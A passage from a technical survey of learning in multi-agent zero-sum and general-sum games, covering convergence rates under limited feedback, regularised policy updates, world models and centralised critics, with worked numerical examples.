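E[Q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where the expectation is over actions a drawn from π, and Q(a) is the worth of action a against the opponent's current policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second term pulls towards the magnet, and the third keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ. The solution has a simple form:

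πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) exp(ηQ(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

For example, suppose a matcher shows heads 60% of the time against an opponent with q = 0.2, so heads is worth 0.2 and tails −0.2. With a uniform magnet, α = 0.25 and η = 0.2, the matcher moves to 61.4% heads, compared with 61.9% without the magnet. If the opponent switched to a fair coin, the two actions would have equal worth, and the magnet would draw the matcher back from 60% to 59.5%.

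When both players use the rule with a uniform magnet, they approach a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Better actions are more likely, but every action keeps some probability. For one-shot games, Sokota and colleagues prove that the current policies converge to this equilibrium if the step size η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. Each step multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + ηα). With α = η = 0.25 and payoffs of ±1, the divergence falls by at least about 6% per step.

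Each player can compute its update without the other's policy, but the theorem assumes that each player knows the exact value of all its actions. A learner in live play has to estimate these values from its own rewards. For poker-like games with several moves, the proof also relies on representing policies as weights on whole sequences of a player's actions. The more natural version, which applies the update separately at each decision, has no such guarantee, though it converged in tests on four small games, including Kuhn poker.

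The rule is close to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with an entropy bonus, a reward for staying random. The KL divergence from a uniform policy equals a constant minus the entropy, so penalising divergence from a uniform magnet is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus. The third term serves the same purpose as PPO's clipping. An early version of PPO used a KL penalty instead of clipping, but with the two policies in the opposite order from this rule. To test the rule with neural networks, Sokota and colleagues only had to reverse that order in an existing PPO program.

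The important difference may be in the settings. With payoffs of ±1 and an entropy bonus of 0.01, the theorem's limit on the step size is η = 0.01. A step of that size changes the ratio between two actions' probabilities by at most about 2%, while PPO's usual clipping range allows changes of about 20%. The limit is sufficient but not necessary, so larger steps might also work. Still, it suggests that PPO with a weak entropy bonus and large steps is prone to cycling.

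With a fixed magnet and a constant α, exploitability levels off above zero. Sokota and colleagues tested two changes, annealing and a magnet that slowly follows the current policy, in small games including two versions of poker. With either change, the exploitability of the current policies kept falling. Both did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker-like games, or better, but worse than CFR+, an improved variant of it.

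*NashDreamer* (2026) uses magnetic mirror descent in games with hidden information, and states that there is no known proof that the rule converges when the penalty weakens or the magnet changes. It contrasts the rule with regularised Nash dynamics, a related method that has convergence results. That method puts the penalty into the players' rewards and keeps the game zero-sum by giving one player whatever the penalty takes from the other. Each player's reward then depends on its opponent's action probabilities, which a rival would not disclose.

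### Adaptive Regularized TD Learning

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) presents Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), an algorithm for Markov games in which players see only the states, their own actions and their own payoffs. Its proof covers a penalty that weakens over time. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a state's estimated value by comparing it with the reward received plus the value of the next state.

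The design starts from a value estimate w(s) for each state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the players trusted these estimates, their choice in state s would be a one-shot game. The payoff for actions a and b would be

(1 − γ) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′), summing over next states s′.

Zhang proves that the duality gap of the whole game is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two errors. The policy updates reduce the first error, which is how far the players' policies are from equilibrium in these local games. The value updates reduce the second, which is how far each w(s) is from the minimax value of its local game.

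Under ARTD, players learn the local games without seeing their payoff tables. In each round a player computes a target, Y = (1 − γ)r + γw(s′), whose average is the local payoff for the two actions taken. In a game with γ = 0.9 and every w equal to 0.5, a reward of 1 gives Y = 0.55 and a reward of 0 gives Y = 0.45. The difference Y − w(s) is then +0.05 or −0.05 for the first player. The player divides this difference by a scale that keeps it between −1 and 1 to get its learning signal. Its estimate for the action it took is the signal divided by that action's probability, and its estimate for every other action is zero. Dividing by the probability corrects for rare actions producing few signals, so the estimate is right on average.

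It also makes the estimates for rare actions very large, so Zhang uses a penalty called the log barrier, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. The penalty is lowest at uniform play and grows without bound as any probability approaches zero. The algorithm also uses the log barrier to measure the distance between the old and new policies. An action with probability x then moves to roughly x/(1 + αxℓ), before the penalty and the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here α is the step size and ℓ is the scaled signal, with losses counted as positive. If α = 0.01 and the player wins with an action that had a 1% chance, its probability rises to at most about 1.01%. An update that measured distance by KL divergence could raise it to about 2.7%. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* had already used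 the barrier for one-shot games.

Markov games add the problem that the local games change whenever w does. If w changed after every move, the payoffs at a rarely visited state could change many times between visits. ARTD therefore divides play into covers. A cover ends once every state has supplied at least one observed transition, so with three states visited in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, it ends after the fifth round. The full cycle is as follows:

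1. During a cover, w and the temperature τ, which sets the strength of the penalty, stay fixed.
2. After each round, the player updates its policy at the state it has just visited. It also updates z(s), a moving average of the targets Y there, which estimates what the current policies earn.
3. When the cover ends, w moves a small fraction of the way towards z. The algorithm first limits the difference between them to at most τ in each state, so the local games can change only slowly.
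4. The temperature falls slightly. It falls more slowly if some z(s) is still further than τ from w(s).

Suppose z(s) is 0.8, w(s) is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. The algorithm treats the difference as 0.1 instead of 0.3, and if no other state has a larger difference, the temperature falls at a third of its usual rate. This keeps the penalty from vanishing before the values have caught up. When the penalty is 1% of the signal's scale, the moving average's learning rate is at least 100 times the policy's step size, which is at least 100 times the step size for w.

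If both players run ARTD, the duality gap of the policies they are playing shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4) after t rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds with high probability for all rounds at once, and the players don't need to know in advance how long they will play. But the constants may be very large. The temperature starts at 512(1 − γ), which outweighs the local payoffs, and the algorithm's speeds depend on a constant c that Zhang requires only to be "sufficiently small". If c were 0.01 in a game with γ = 0.9 and two actions per player, the temperature would need about 100 million covers to fall from 51.2 to 1.

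The proof assumes a limit L on expected hitting times. Whatever fixed policies the two players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most L. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input. The assumption fails in the many games where a player can keep play away from some state. In a series of chess games, for example, a player who never opens with the king's pawn ensures that many positions never occur.

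ARTD also relies on a form of agreement between the players. Their rewards are exact opposites and both see the states, so each can compute the same z, w and τ without communicating, provided they start from the same initial values and apply the same rule throughout. Two developers could arrange this by adopting a published algorithm, but rivals may have no reason to stick to it. Even if they did, their estimates would drift apart in a market where each firm sees only its own noisy profit.

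Zhang's second guarantee needs less cooperation, because ARTD is rational. If the opponent's policy settles, by whatever rule, a player running ARTD eventually earns as much as a best response would. The result holds for the policy being played, not only for an average, but Zhang gives no rate for it, and it requires the same limit on hitting times. Neither guarantee covers an opponent who keeps changing its policy by some other rule. The method of Tian and colleagues limits a player's average losses even against such an opponent.

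## The cost in samples

Players who see only their own payoffs can reach an equilibrium, but they usually need more games than players who see more. Researchers measure this by how fast the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, shrinks with the number of rounds t. A gap that shrinks like t^(−1/2) reaches 0.1 after about 100 rounds, while one that shrinks like t^(−1/4) takes about 10,000. These counts ignore constants and logarithms, which can be very large, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a training run.

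### When the policies in play must converge

Under bandit feedback, where players see only the rewards of the actions they take, ordinary no-regret learners bring their average policies to equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), the best any method can guarantee. Fiegel and colleagues proved that the policies actually played cannot converge that fast if the players never see each other's actions. The best possible guarantee is then t^(−1/4) in the root-mean-square gap.

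The proof uses a one-shot game in which each player has two actions. In every round the row player pays the column player either 1 or nothing, and the table gives the probability that it pays 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Here ε is a small number between −1/12 and 1/12, and the row player doesn't know whether it is positive or negative. The column player should play left half the time in either case. The row player should play top with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is about 67% if ε = 1/12 and 40% if ε = −1/12. Whatever policy the row player chooses, the gap is at least |ε|/2 for one of the two signs.

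The row player therefore has to learn the sign of ε from its own payments. If the column player plays left with probability 1/2 + δ, the row player pays with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε after playing top, and 1/2 − δ/3 after playing bottom.

The unknown ε appears only multiplied by δ. When the column player is exactly at equilibrium, δ is 0 and both actions give the row player a loss of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever ε is, so the row player's record contains no information about ε.

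Suppose ε is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the column player always plays left, playing top gives the row player a loss of 1 in 65.7% of rounds in one case and 67.7% in the other. Telling apart two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by d takes on the order of 1/d² tosses, so the row player needs about 2,500 rounds to tell which value ε has. If the column player is close to equilibrium, with δ = 0.01, the percentages differ by only 0.04 percentage points, and the row player needs about six million rounds.

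To keep the gap near g, the column player must keep δ to about g, and the row player must detect an ε of about g. The difference in payoff rates is then about g², which takes about 1/g⁴ rounds to detect, so g shrinks like t^(−1/4). When only the average policies matter, the column player can stay far from equilibrium while the row player learns, so the difference is about g and takes about 1/g² rounds to detect.

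Players can do a little better if only the expected gap matters. The column player can play near equilibrium in most rounds and experiment in a fraction g of them, which adds about g to the expected gap. The row player then needs 1/g³ rounds, for a rate of t^(−1/3). The root-mean-square gap gives more weight to rare bad rounds, so it allows experiments in only a fraction g² of all rounds, which again gives t^(−1/4).

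| Target gap | Average policies (t^(−1/2)) | Policies in play, expected gap (t^(−1/3)) | Policies in play, root-mean-square gap (t^(−1/4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

Fiegel and colleagues matched these limits with their shared-seed method. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* later reached t^(−1/4) without coordination between the players. Its bound holds at every round with high probability, and a version for poker-like games, with several moves and hidden information, has the same rate. The proof does not compute the constants, which would be high in theory, according to the paper.

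A developer who only wants a good policy at the end of training can use the average policy and avoid the slower rate. This doesn't help rivals who learn by playing each other, because they face each other's current policies.

### What seeing the opponent's moves saves

The lower bound depends on the row player never seeing the column player's action. If the row player saw it, it could count its payments separately for top against left and top against right. Even with the column player exactly at equilibrium, the row player pays 1 in 65.7% or 67.7% of the rounds with top against left, depending on ε, so a few thousand rounds are again enough. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who see each other's moves could estimate the whole payoff table this way and play its equilibrium, which gives a rate of t^(−1/2).

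Their remark assumes that the players keep using every action often, which they shouldn't do in many games because some actions are bad. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, proved that the simple remedy, playing the best estimate of the equilibrium with some random exploration mixed in, is guaranteed to converge only at a rate of t^(−1/4). They illustrate the difficulty with a game in which ε is again small, positive and unknown. The entries are the row player's losses.

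| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

Suppose the players want to know whether it is safe for both to play their third action. Either could gain ε by switching to its second action, so the gap is 2ε. However many times they both play their third action, they learn only that the payoff is 0. To measure ε, one player has to use its second action, which loses a point if the other plays its first. A learner with no opponent doesn't have this problem, because trying an option shows how good it is.

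Hait and colleagues overcame this with an algorithm that changes its policies only about log t times in t rounds. At each change it estimates the payoff table and solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, which keeps every action in use. The policies in play converge at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduced the number of rounds needed for a gap of g from about d⁴/g² to about d/g², where d is the number of actions. No method can improve on the new figure by more than logarithmic factors. With ten actions per player and a gap of 0.1, this reduces the requirement from about a million rounds to about a thousand.

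Rivals can sometimes observe what these methods require. Hait and colleagues point out that companies see their competitors' prices and bidders in advertising auctions can see the winning bid. But Zhang's algorithm needs more than observation, because each player computes both players' policies from the shared record and uses them in its own updates. The calculation is wrong if the opponent follows a different rule.

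### Guarantees for Markov games

A one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state, so the t^(−1/4) limit also applies to Markov games when the players can't see each other's actions. Until recently, the known methods converged much more slowly than this limit.

*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent...* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gave the first convergence rate for the final policies of two players who follow the same rule and see only states and their own payoffs. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) removed the coordination that this method needs. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) analysed learners that move towards randomised best responses. Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), Zhang's method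 from the previous section, is the first to reach a rate of t^(−1/4).

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ | Finite hitting times with a known bound; length of training set in advance; players hold their policies fixed over the same stretches |
| *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* | Final policies, on average, from a fixed starting distribution | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ | Every pair of fixed deterministic policies reaches all states, with no regular cycle; length of training set in advance |
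| Cai and colleagues, first method | Policies in play at every round, with high probability | Just slower than t^(−1/9) | Over 10⁹ | Finite hitting times, bound not needed |
| Cai and colleagues, second method | Average gap in the states visited, if later play is perfect | t^(−1/10) | 10¹⁰ | None on the game |
| Zhang, ARTD | Policies in play at every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ | Finite hitting times, bound not needed |

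The hitting time is the expected time to get from one state to another. Wei and colleagues bound the distance between the policies and equilibrium, and Zhang converts that bound into a gap to get the rate in the table. Their count for a gap of 0.1 comes from about 100 policy updates, each preceded by about a million steps of play to measure the payoffs accurately.

The constants behind these counts can matter more than the rates. In the bound of Wei and colleagues, the number of rounds grows with the inverse of the step size to the seventh power. The step size is at most one ten-thousandth, so this factor alone is at least 10²⁸. In the bound of Cai and colleagues, the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/(9+ν)), where ν is a small number that can be chosen, but it also grows with the longest hitting time L to the power 2 + 1/ν. If L is 100, choosing ν = 1 gives a rate of t^(−1/10) and a factor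 of a million. Choosing ν = 0.1 improves the rate slightly, to t^(−1/9.1), but raises the factor to 10²⁴. Zhang's bound grows only with the fourth root of L + 1, which is about 3 when L is 100, though its other constants may also be large.

The second method of Cai and colleagues is the only one in the table that works for games like chess, where a player can permanently keep play away from some positions. Its guarantee, which they call path convergence, is correspondingly weaker. Players need to do well only in positions that arise, and the calculation of how well they do assumes perfect play from then on. Path convergence ensures that both players' average winnings approach the value of the game, but a new opponent could steer play into positions that the players never learned.

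One earlier result requires fewer samples than all of these, but only up to a smoothing bias, an error that remains however long the players train because their best responses are deliberately randomised. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that, up to this bias, independent learners need about 1/g² samples to reach an accuracy of g in Markov games, and about 1/g in one-shot games. This result doesn't contradict the t^(−1/4) limit, which concerns gaps that shrink to zero.

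### Where independence saves samples

Decentralised training can also reduce the number of samples needed, because a learner that ignores the other players' actions has less to estimate. A method that estimates the value of every combination of actions needs data on each one, and ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations.

V-learning, by Jin, Liu and colleagues, avoids this growth. It extends Nash V-learning, a 2020 algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, to many players and general rewards. Each player keeps one value V(s) for each state and step of the game, with no separate values for combinations of actions. In a game of H steps, each player does the following on its nth visit to state s:

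1. It draws an action from its current policy at s, and sees its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It changes V(s) to (1 − α)V(s) + α(r + V(s′) + bonus), with α = (H + 1)/(H + n). The bonus shrinks with the number of visits, so states the player hardly knows look attractive and it explores them.
3. It updates its policy at s with a single-player bandit algorithm, which makes the action more likely if r + V(s′) was high. As in ARTD, the algorithm divides its estimate by the action's probability.

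With H = 10, α falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.55 on the tenth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Recent visits therefore count for more than they would in a plain average, which helps when the other players are still changing their policies. The number of games V-learning needs grows with the largest number of actions any player has. With ten players and five actions each, every player learns five probabilities per state and step.

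The drawback to these savings, as Wei and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both note, is that the policies played during Nash V-learning have not been proved to converge. V-learning instead outputs a mixture of past policies. To play it, the players pick a past game at random. When they reach a state, they pick one of the earlier visits to it, with probabilities that match the weights in V(s), and use the policy from that visit. At the next state they do the same, using only visits made before the game they picked. The players have to store their whole learning history, so the size of the mixture grows in proportion to the length of training.

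Outside zero-sum games, the players also have to make the same random picks. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction in training. In half of the stored visits the first driver goes and the second waits, and in the other half the roles are reversed. The drivers never crash if both use the same stored visit, but if each picks its own, both go a quarter of the time. The shared pick makes the result a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which no player would gain by switching to a policy of its own before the pick is made. Rivals in a two-player zero-sum game don't need a shared pick, because each can pick separately and still be close to minimax.

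Pooling information doesn't have to make the number of samples grow with the number of joint actions either. Zhang's method for one-shot games uses both players' actions, but it stores no payoff table and the number of samples it needs grows only in proportion to d. V-learning therefore needs fewer samples than methods that estimate every combination of actions, but not necessarily fewer than every method that uses all players' actions.

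### Arbitrary opponents and general-sum games

The rates so far assume that both players run the same algorithm. Against an arbitrary opponent, the method of Tian and colleagues secures close to the minimax value on average, but a learner can't count on more. Over T games of H steps, a learner's total shortfall against the best fixed policy can be as large as the smaller of √(2^H T) and T, up to a constant, even if the opponent's policies depend only on the current state. Tian and colleagues and, in 2022, Qinghua Liu and colleagues established this lower bound, which Ablin and Cohen (2025) restate in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*.

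With 20 steps, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.1 can take about 100 million games, and with 30 steps about 100 billion. Computing time is also an obstacle. Ablin and Cohen cite a 2020 proof that finding a best response to an adversarial opponent in a zero-sum Markov game is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner is told whether the sum of certain bits in a string is odd or even, and has to work out which bits are being summed even though some of the answers are wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists.

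Ablin and Cohen also study a learner that sees its opponent's actions but not the payoffs. The games are zero-sum and symmetric in every state, meaning that swapping the two players' actions swaps their payoffs, and the value of such a game is 0. The learner can keep its average result close to 0 by imitating the opponent's actions state by state, even if the opponent knows the whole game. With n actions and S states, the average result is within about n√(SH/T) of 0. The learner can't profit from the opponent's mistakes this way, and the method doesn't apply to games where the players start in unequal positions.

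General-sum games are harder even when every player cooperates in learning. In a one-shot game played repeatedly, the empirical distribution of independent no-regret learners' joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This argument fails in Markov games because a player who had followed another policy would have reached different states, and its rewards there would have depended on the other players' policies, which were also changing.

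Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved in 2023 that no polynomial-time algorithm can give every player vanishing regret in general-sum Markov games if the players run it independently. The result assumes that problems in the class PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria, have no efficient solution. It also holds if one controller runs all the players, as long as their policies randomise independently. A developer therefore cannot avoid this difficulty by pooling the players' data, but can avoid it by letting them share random draws, as V-learning does.

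Yorulmaz and colleagues proved a similar result for discounted games. Under a stronger assumption about how long PPAD problems take to solve, they showed that for every fixed discount factor there is a level of accuracy that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach. The result concerns sparse coarse correlated equilibria, which mix a limited number of joint policies.

They also give an algorithm for independent learners in games with no special structure. If the players get full feedback, the joint record of play after T games of H steps is within about T^(−3/(3H+1)) of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 200,000 games with five steps and about 10²⁰ with 20 steps. The limited-feedback version depends on the horizon in the same way and also requires that the states be reachable.

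Discounting helps because players can ignore rewards that come late enough. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.5, everything after the first five steps adds up to less than 0.1. The number of steps that matter grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so the number of games is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial in the accuracy but slower than an exponential. That can still be far too many games. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps matter, and the same formula gives about 10⁴⁴ games.

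### Learning a model of the game

Another way to save samples is to learn a world model, a simulator fitted to recorded play, and then train policies on simulated games. This is attractive when real games take a lot of resources to run, as in cyber defence. *NashDreamer* applies it to two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Its world model is trained on both players' actions and observations, while each policy uses only its own player's history. *NashDreamer* argues that this central training is a "mathematical necessity" for learning a sound model.

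The argument rests on what a player can infer when the opponent's actions are hidden. Suppose a network defender sees a server fail one night in ten. The server may be faulty, or an intruder may attack it one night in ten. Both explanations fit the defender's data equally well, so a model fitted to that data describes how the network behaves against this particular intruder. The model goes wrong when the intruder changes tactics, and an intruder who knows this can exploit it. If the data also includes the intruder's actions, the model can separate the two causes.

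A central model can also learn rock-paper-scissors from only nine rounds, one for each pair of moves, and the policies can then train entirely in simulation. The paper compares a central model with one trained on only one player's moves, using a variant where the payoffs double whenever at least one player shows paper. The central model learned the payoffs perfectly, while the other model ended up with a larger error than it had before training.

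This variant has the same problem as the game of Fiegel and colleagues. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 40%, and each move earns 0 on average. A player can't learn anything about the rules from its average payoffs once the opponent plays this way.

The individual payoffs still contain some information about the opponent's moves. A player who shows rock gets 1, 0 or −2, depending on whether the opponent shows scissors, rock or paper, so it can tell that the opponent has three replies and how often each one occurs. It is harder to work out which payoffs from the player's other moves correspond to the same reply. The player could match them by frequency, but rock and scissors are equally common at equilibrium, so frequency can't distinguish those two. The test shows only that one kind of model failed without the opponent's moves, and a better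 method might have recovered part of the table.

*NashDreamer* measures how many samples the world model saves by comparing learning rules with and without it after the same amount of real play. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, regularised Nash dynamics with the model reached its usual final exploitability in about a quarter of the real games. In five-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, the model also saved many games, but reusing stored data would save roughly as many.

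In Leduc poker, a small poker game, the default version did worse than learning without a model. The model failed to distinguish the private cards dealt at the start, so the policies trained on the wrong game. Changing the training weights brought the results back to about the level reached with stored data, but the model still sometimes dealt the same card twice.

In two larger games, the researchers estimated the gap by training opponents to exploit each finished policy. The table gives the results after 30,000 training batches, where lower values are better.

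| Game | Learning rule | Without world model | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | Regularised Nash dynamics | 0.356 | 0.168 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | Regularised Nash dynamics | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | Magnetic mirror descent | 1.022 | 0.817 |

The model helped one learning rule in each game and made little difference to the other. Results varied considerably between the ten training runs, so the size of even the largest improvement is uncertain. Apart from the rock-paper-scissors test, these experiments compare learning with and without a model, so they don't measure how much worse the same model would do if it saw only one player's data.

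The claim of necessity holds only for a learner that wants to separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits, which generally requires knowing what the opponent did. A learner can play well without knowing the rules. ARTD reaches equilibrium without a model of how the game works, and a model of the game against one fixed opponent is enough to find the best response to that opponent.

Seeing the opponent's actions is also a weaker requirement than central training, and a chess player can do it without sharing any data. When cards are hidden, seeing the actions isn't enough, and *NashDreamer* assumes that the two players' records together determine everything that happened in the game. A developer who controls both players already has those records, but rival firms would have to pool their logs.

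## Critics and the variance of policy gradients

The number of games a learner needs also depends on how noisy its policy updates are. In actor-critic methods, some of the noise comes from errors in the critic, which the agent learns from a limited number of results. Updates can be noisy even with a perfect critic, because an action's score may depend on what the opponent happened to do that time. A central critic is usually easier to learn than a local one, but it can make the updates noisier.

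### Scoring a coin in four ways

Suppose both players in matching pennies are at equilibrium, so each shows heads half the time. After each round, the matcher multiplies the score of its action by η, then adds the result to its bias p if it showed heads or subtracts it if it showed tails. The table gives the score for heads under four methods.

| How the matcher scores heads | Mismatcher showed heads | Mismatcher showed tails | What the score requires |
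|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | +1 | −1 | One round of play |
| Exact local critic | 0 | 0 | Many rounds against the current opponent |
| Exact central critic | +1 | −1 | The four payoffs and the opponent's coin |
| Exact central critic, averaged over the opponent's policy | 0 | 0 | The four payoffs and the opponent's probabilities |

The average update is 0 in every row, which is correct at equilibrium. With the exact local critic, p does not change. With the central critic, p moves by η every round, up or down at random, as it would with no critic. In a one-move game, a critic given both coins only reproduces the payoff the matcher has just received.

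The same happens away from equilibrium. If the mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time, the exact local critic scores heads 0.2 and tails −0.2, so p rises by 0.2η every round. With the central critic's scores, the updates are as noisy as in plain REINFORCE.

The local critic is much harder to learn than the central critic. In matching pennies at equilibrium, its correct value is 0, but every result is +1 or −1. After 100 plays of heads, the standard error of its estimate is still 0.1, half the advantage available against an opponent who plays one side 60% of the time. The central critic can be learned from one play of each pair of coins, because the four payoffs never change.

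The opponent also changes while the local critic is learning. In the earlier example of players circling outwards, the mismatcher's bias over the first five policies is 0, −0.04, −0.08, −0.12 and −0.15. Suppose the matcher plays heads 25 times against each of the first four and averages all 100 results. Its estimate for heads will be about −0.06 on average, with a standard error of 0.1, but the true value against the fifth policy is −0.15. If it uses only the latest 25 results, the error from stale data falls by more than half, but the standard error doubles to 0.2.

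The matcher has to average over the opponent's choices. With a local critic, this happens while the critic learns, whereas with a central critic it happens in the policy updates, over many noisy steps. The matcher can avoid both only if it knows the opponent's probabilities and calculates the average directly.

### Equal on average, noisier in each step

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved general versions of these observations for teams. Write hᵢ for everything agent i has observed and done so far and aᵢ for its action, and h and a for the histories and actions of all the agents. If both critics are exact, the local critic's value is an average of the central critic's values:

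Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ].

An update multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ), which depends only on the agent's own history and action. Averaging over the other agents before or after this multiplication therefore gives the same result, so the expected update is the same with either critic, which is their first theorem.

Their second theorem states that the variance of the update with a central critic is at least as large as with a local one, for every parameter of the policy. The difference is proportional to the average of

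Var[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ] × (∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ))².

In matching pennies with p = 0, the first factor is 1 − q², where q is the mismatcher's bias, and the second is 1. The extra variance is therefore 1 at equilibrium, where q = 0, and 0.96 when q = 0.2.

Lyu and colleagues trace the extra variance to the other agents' actions and observations. Their example for actions is two agents making breakfast, where cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner chooses at random, an exact local critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the partner's choice. Their example for observations is a task in which an agent earns r for correctly guessing a random bit that only its partner can see, and loses r for a wrong guess. A local critic always values a guess at 0, while a central critic is given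 the bit and values the guess at r or −r, which has a variance of r². Hidden cards in poker add variance in the same way.

The proofs don't rely on teammates sharing a reward, so they also cover a player in a competitive game whose critic estimates that player's own reward, as long as the other players' policies stay fixed while the critic learns. The most important assumption is that both critics are exact, which rules out the errors that a central critic is supposed to reduce. Lyu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect that in practice central critics give less biased but more variable updates.

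Their experiments compared the two critics on cooperative tasks, usually over 20 runs. Performance was similar on most, including small battles in the video game StarCraft, but the central critic was less stable on a few. In Dec-Tiger, two agents must open the same door out of two, one of which has a tiger behind it. They can listen for the tiger first. With a central critic, the agents stopped listening and opened a door they had settled on in advance. In a task where agents chase a moving target, the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, which gives the agents more possible observations. None of these tasks has an opponent that learns, so they don't show how the trade-off works out when agents compete.

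### Critics that see only the state

Many central critics take the simulator's true state as input and leave out the agents' histories. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can bias the updates, so that they point the wrong way even on average. The bias arises because the state doesn't include what the agents know, which affects how they will act.

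Dec-Tiger shows how large the error can be. Listening gives a reward of −2 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door together gives 20, and opening different doors gives −100. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that looks safer. A critic that sees only the tiger's position values listening together at −18.175 regardless of what the agents have heard, because it averages over all their possible observations. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain where it is. Listening again and then opening the right-hand door is then worth 19.93, not counting the reward for listening.

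The same problem can arise in competitive games with hidden information. In phantom tic-tac-toe, a player who has discovered where the opponent's marks are is better off than one who hasn't, even if the board is the same.

Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories, which removes the bias. In theory, the updates then have at least as much variance as with joint histories alone, which in turn give at least as much as a local critic. The critic with both inputs still often did best in their experiments, probably because it is easier to learn accurately.

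The bias matters little when the hidden information hardly affects what an agent should do. Lyu and colleagues found this in a standard set of cooperative StarCraft battles, where critics given only the state did best in most scenarios. But Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a different algorithm on the same set and found that a critic given all the agents' observations did slightly better than one given the full state. The full-state critic learned much more slowly on two hard battles and often failed. The best choice of input evidently depends on the algorithm as well as the game.

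### Central critics in competitive games

Researchers have used centralised critics to train competing agents since 2017, when Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG. It has a separate critic for each agent, so the agents' rewards can conflict, whereas COMA, from the same period, trains a team with one shared critic. MADDPG's competitive tasks included predator-prey chases. Lowe and colleagues report that it did better than agents that learned independently.

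Part of this advantage probably comes from reusing old games. MADDPG keeps past games in a replay buffer and trains its critics on them. Once the opponent has changed its policy, old results mislead a central critic less than a local one, because the central critic sees what the opponent did. PPO mostly learns from fresh games, so a central critic has less of an advantage there. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though other methods have adopted its central critic.

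The best-known example from a competitive game is AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II better than 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind (2019), which built it, described a "centralised value baseline" in the first version. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the critic received information from both players' perspectives during training, to reduce variance.

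They tested this choice by training agents with and without the opponent's information in the critic, on one map and with both sides playing the same race. The average win rate was 82% with the information and 22% without it. The opponents in this test were fixed, so the benefit must have come from the hidden information itself, not from keeping up with a changing opponent.

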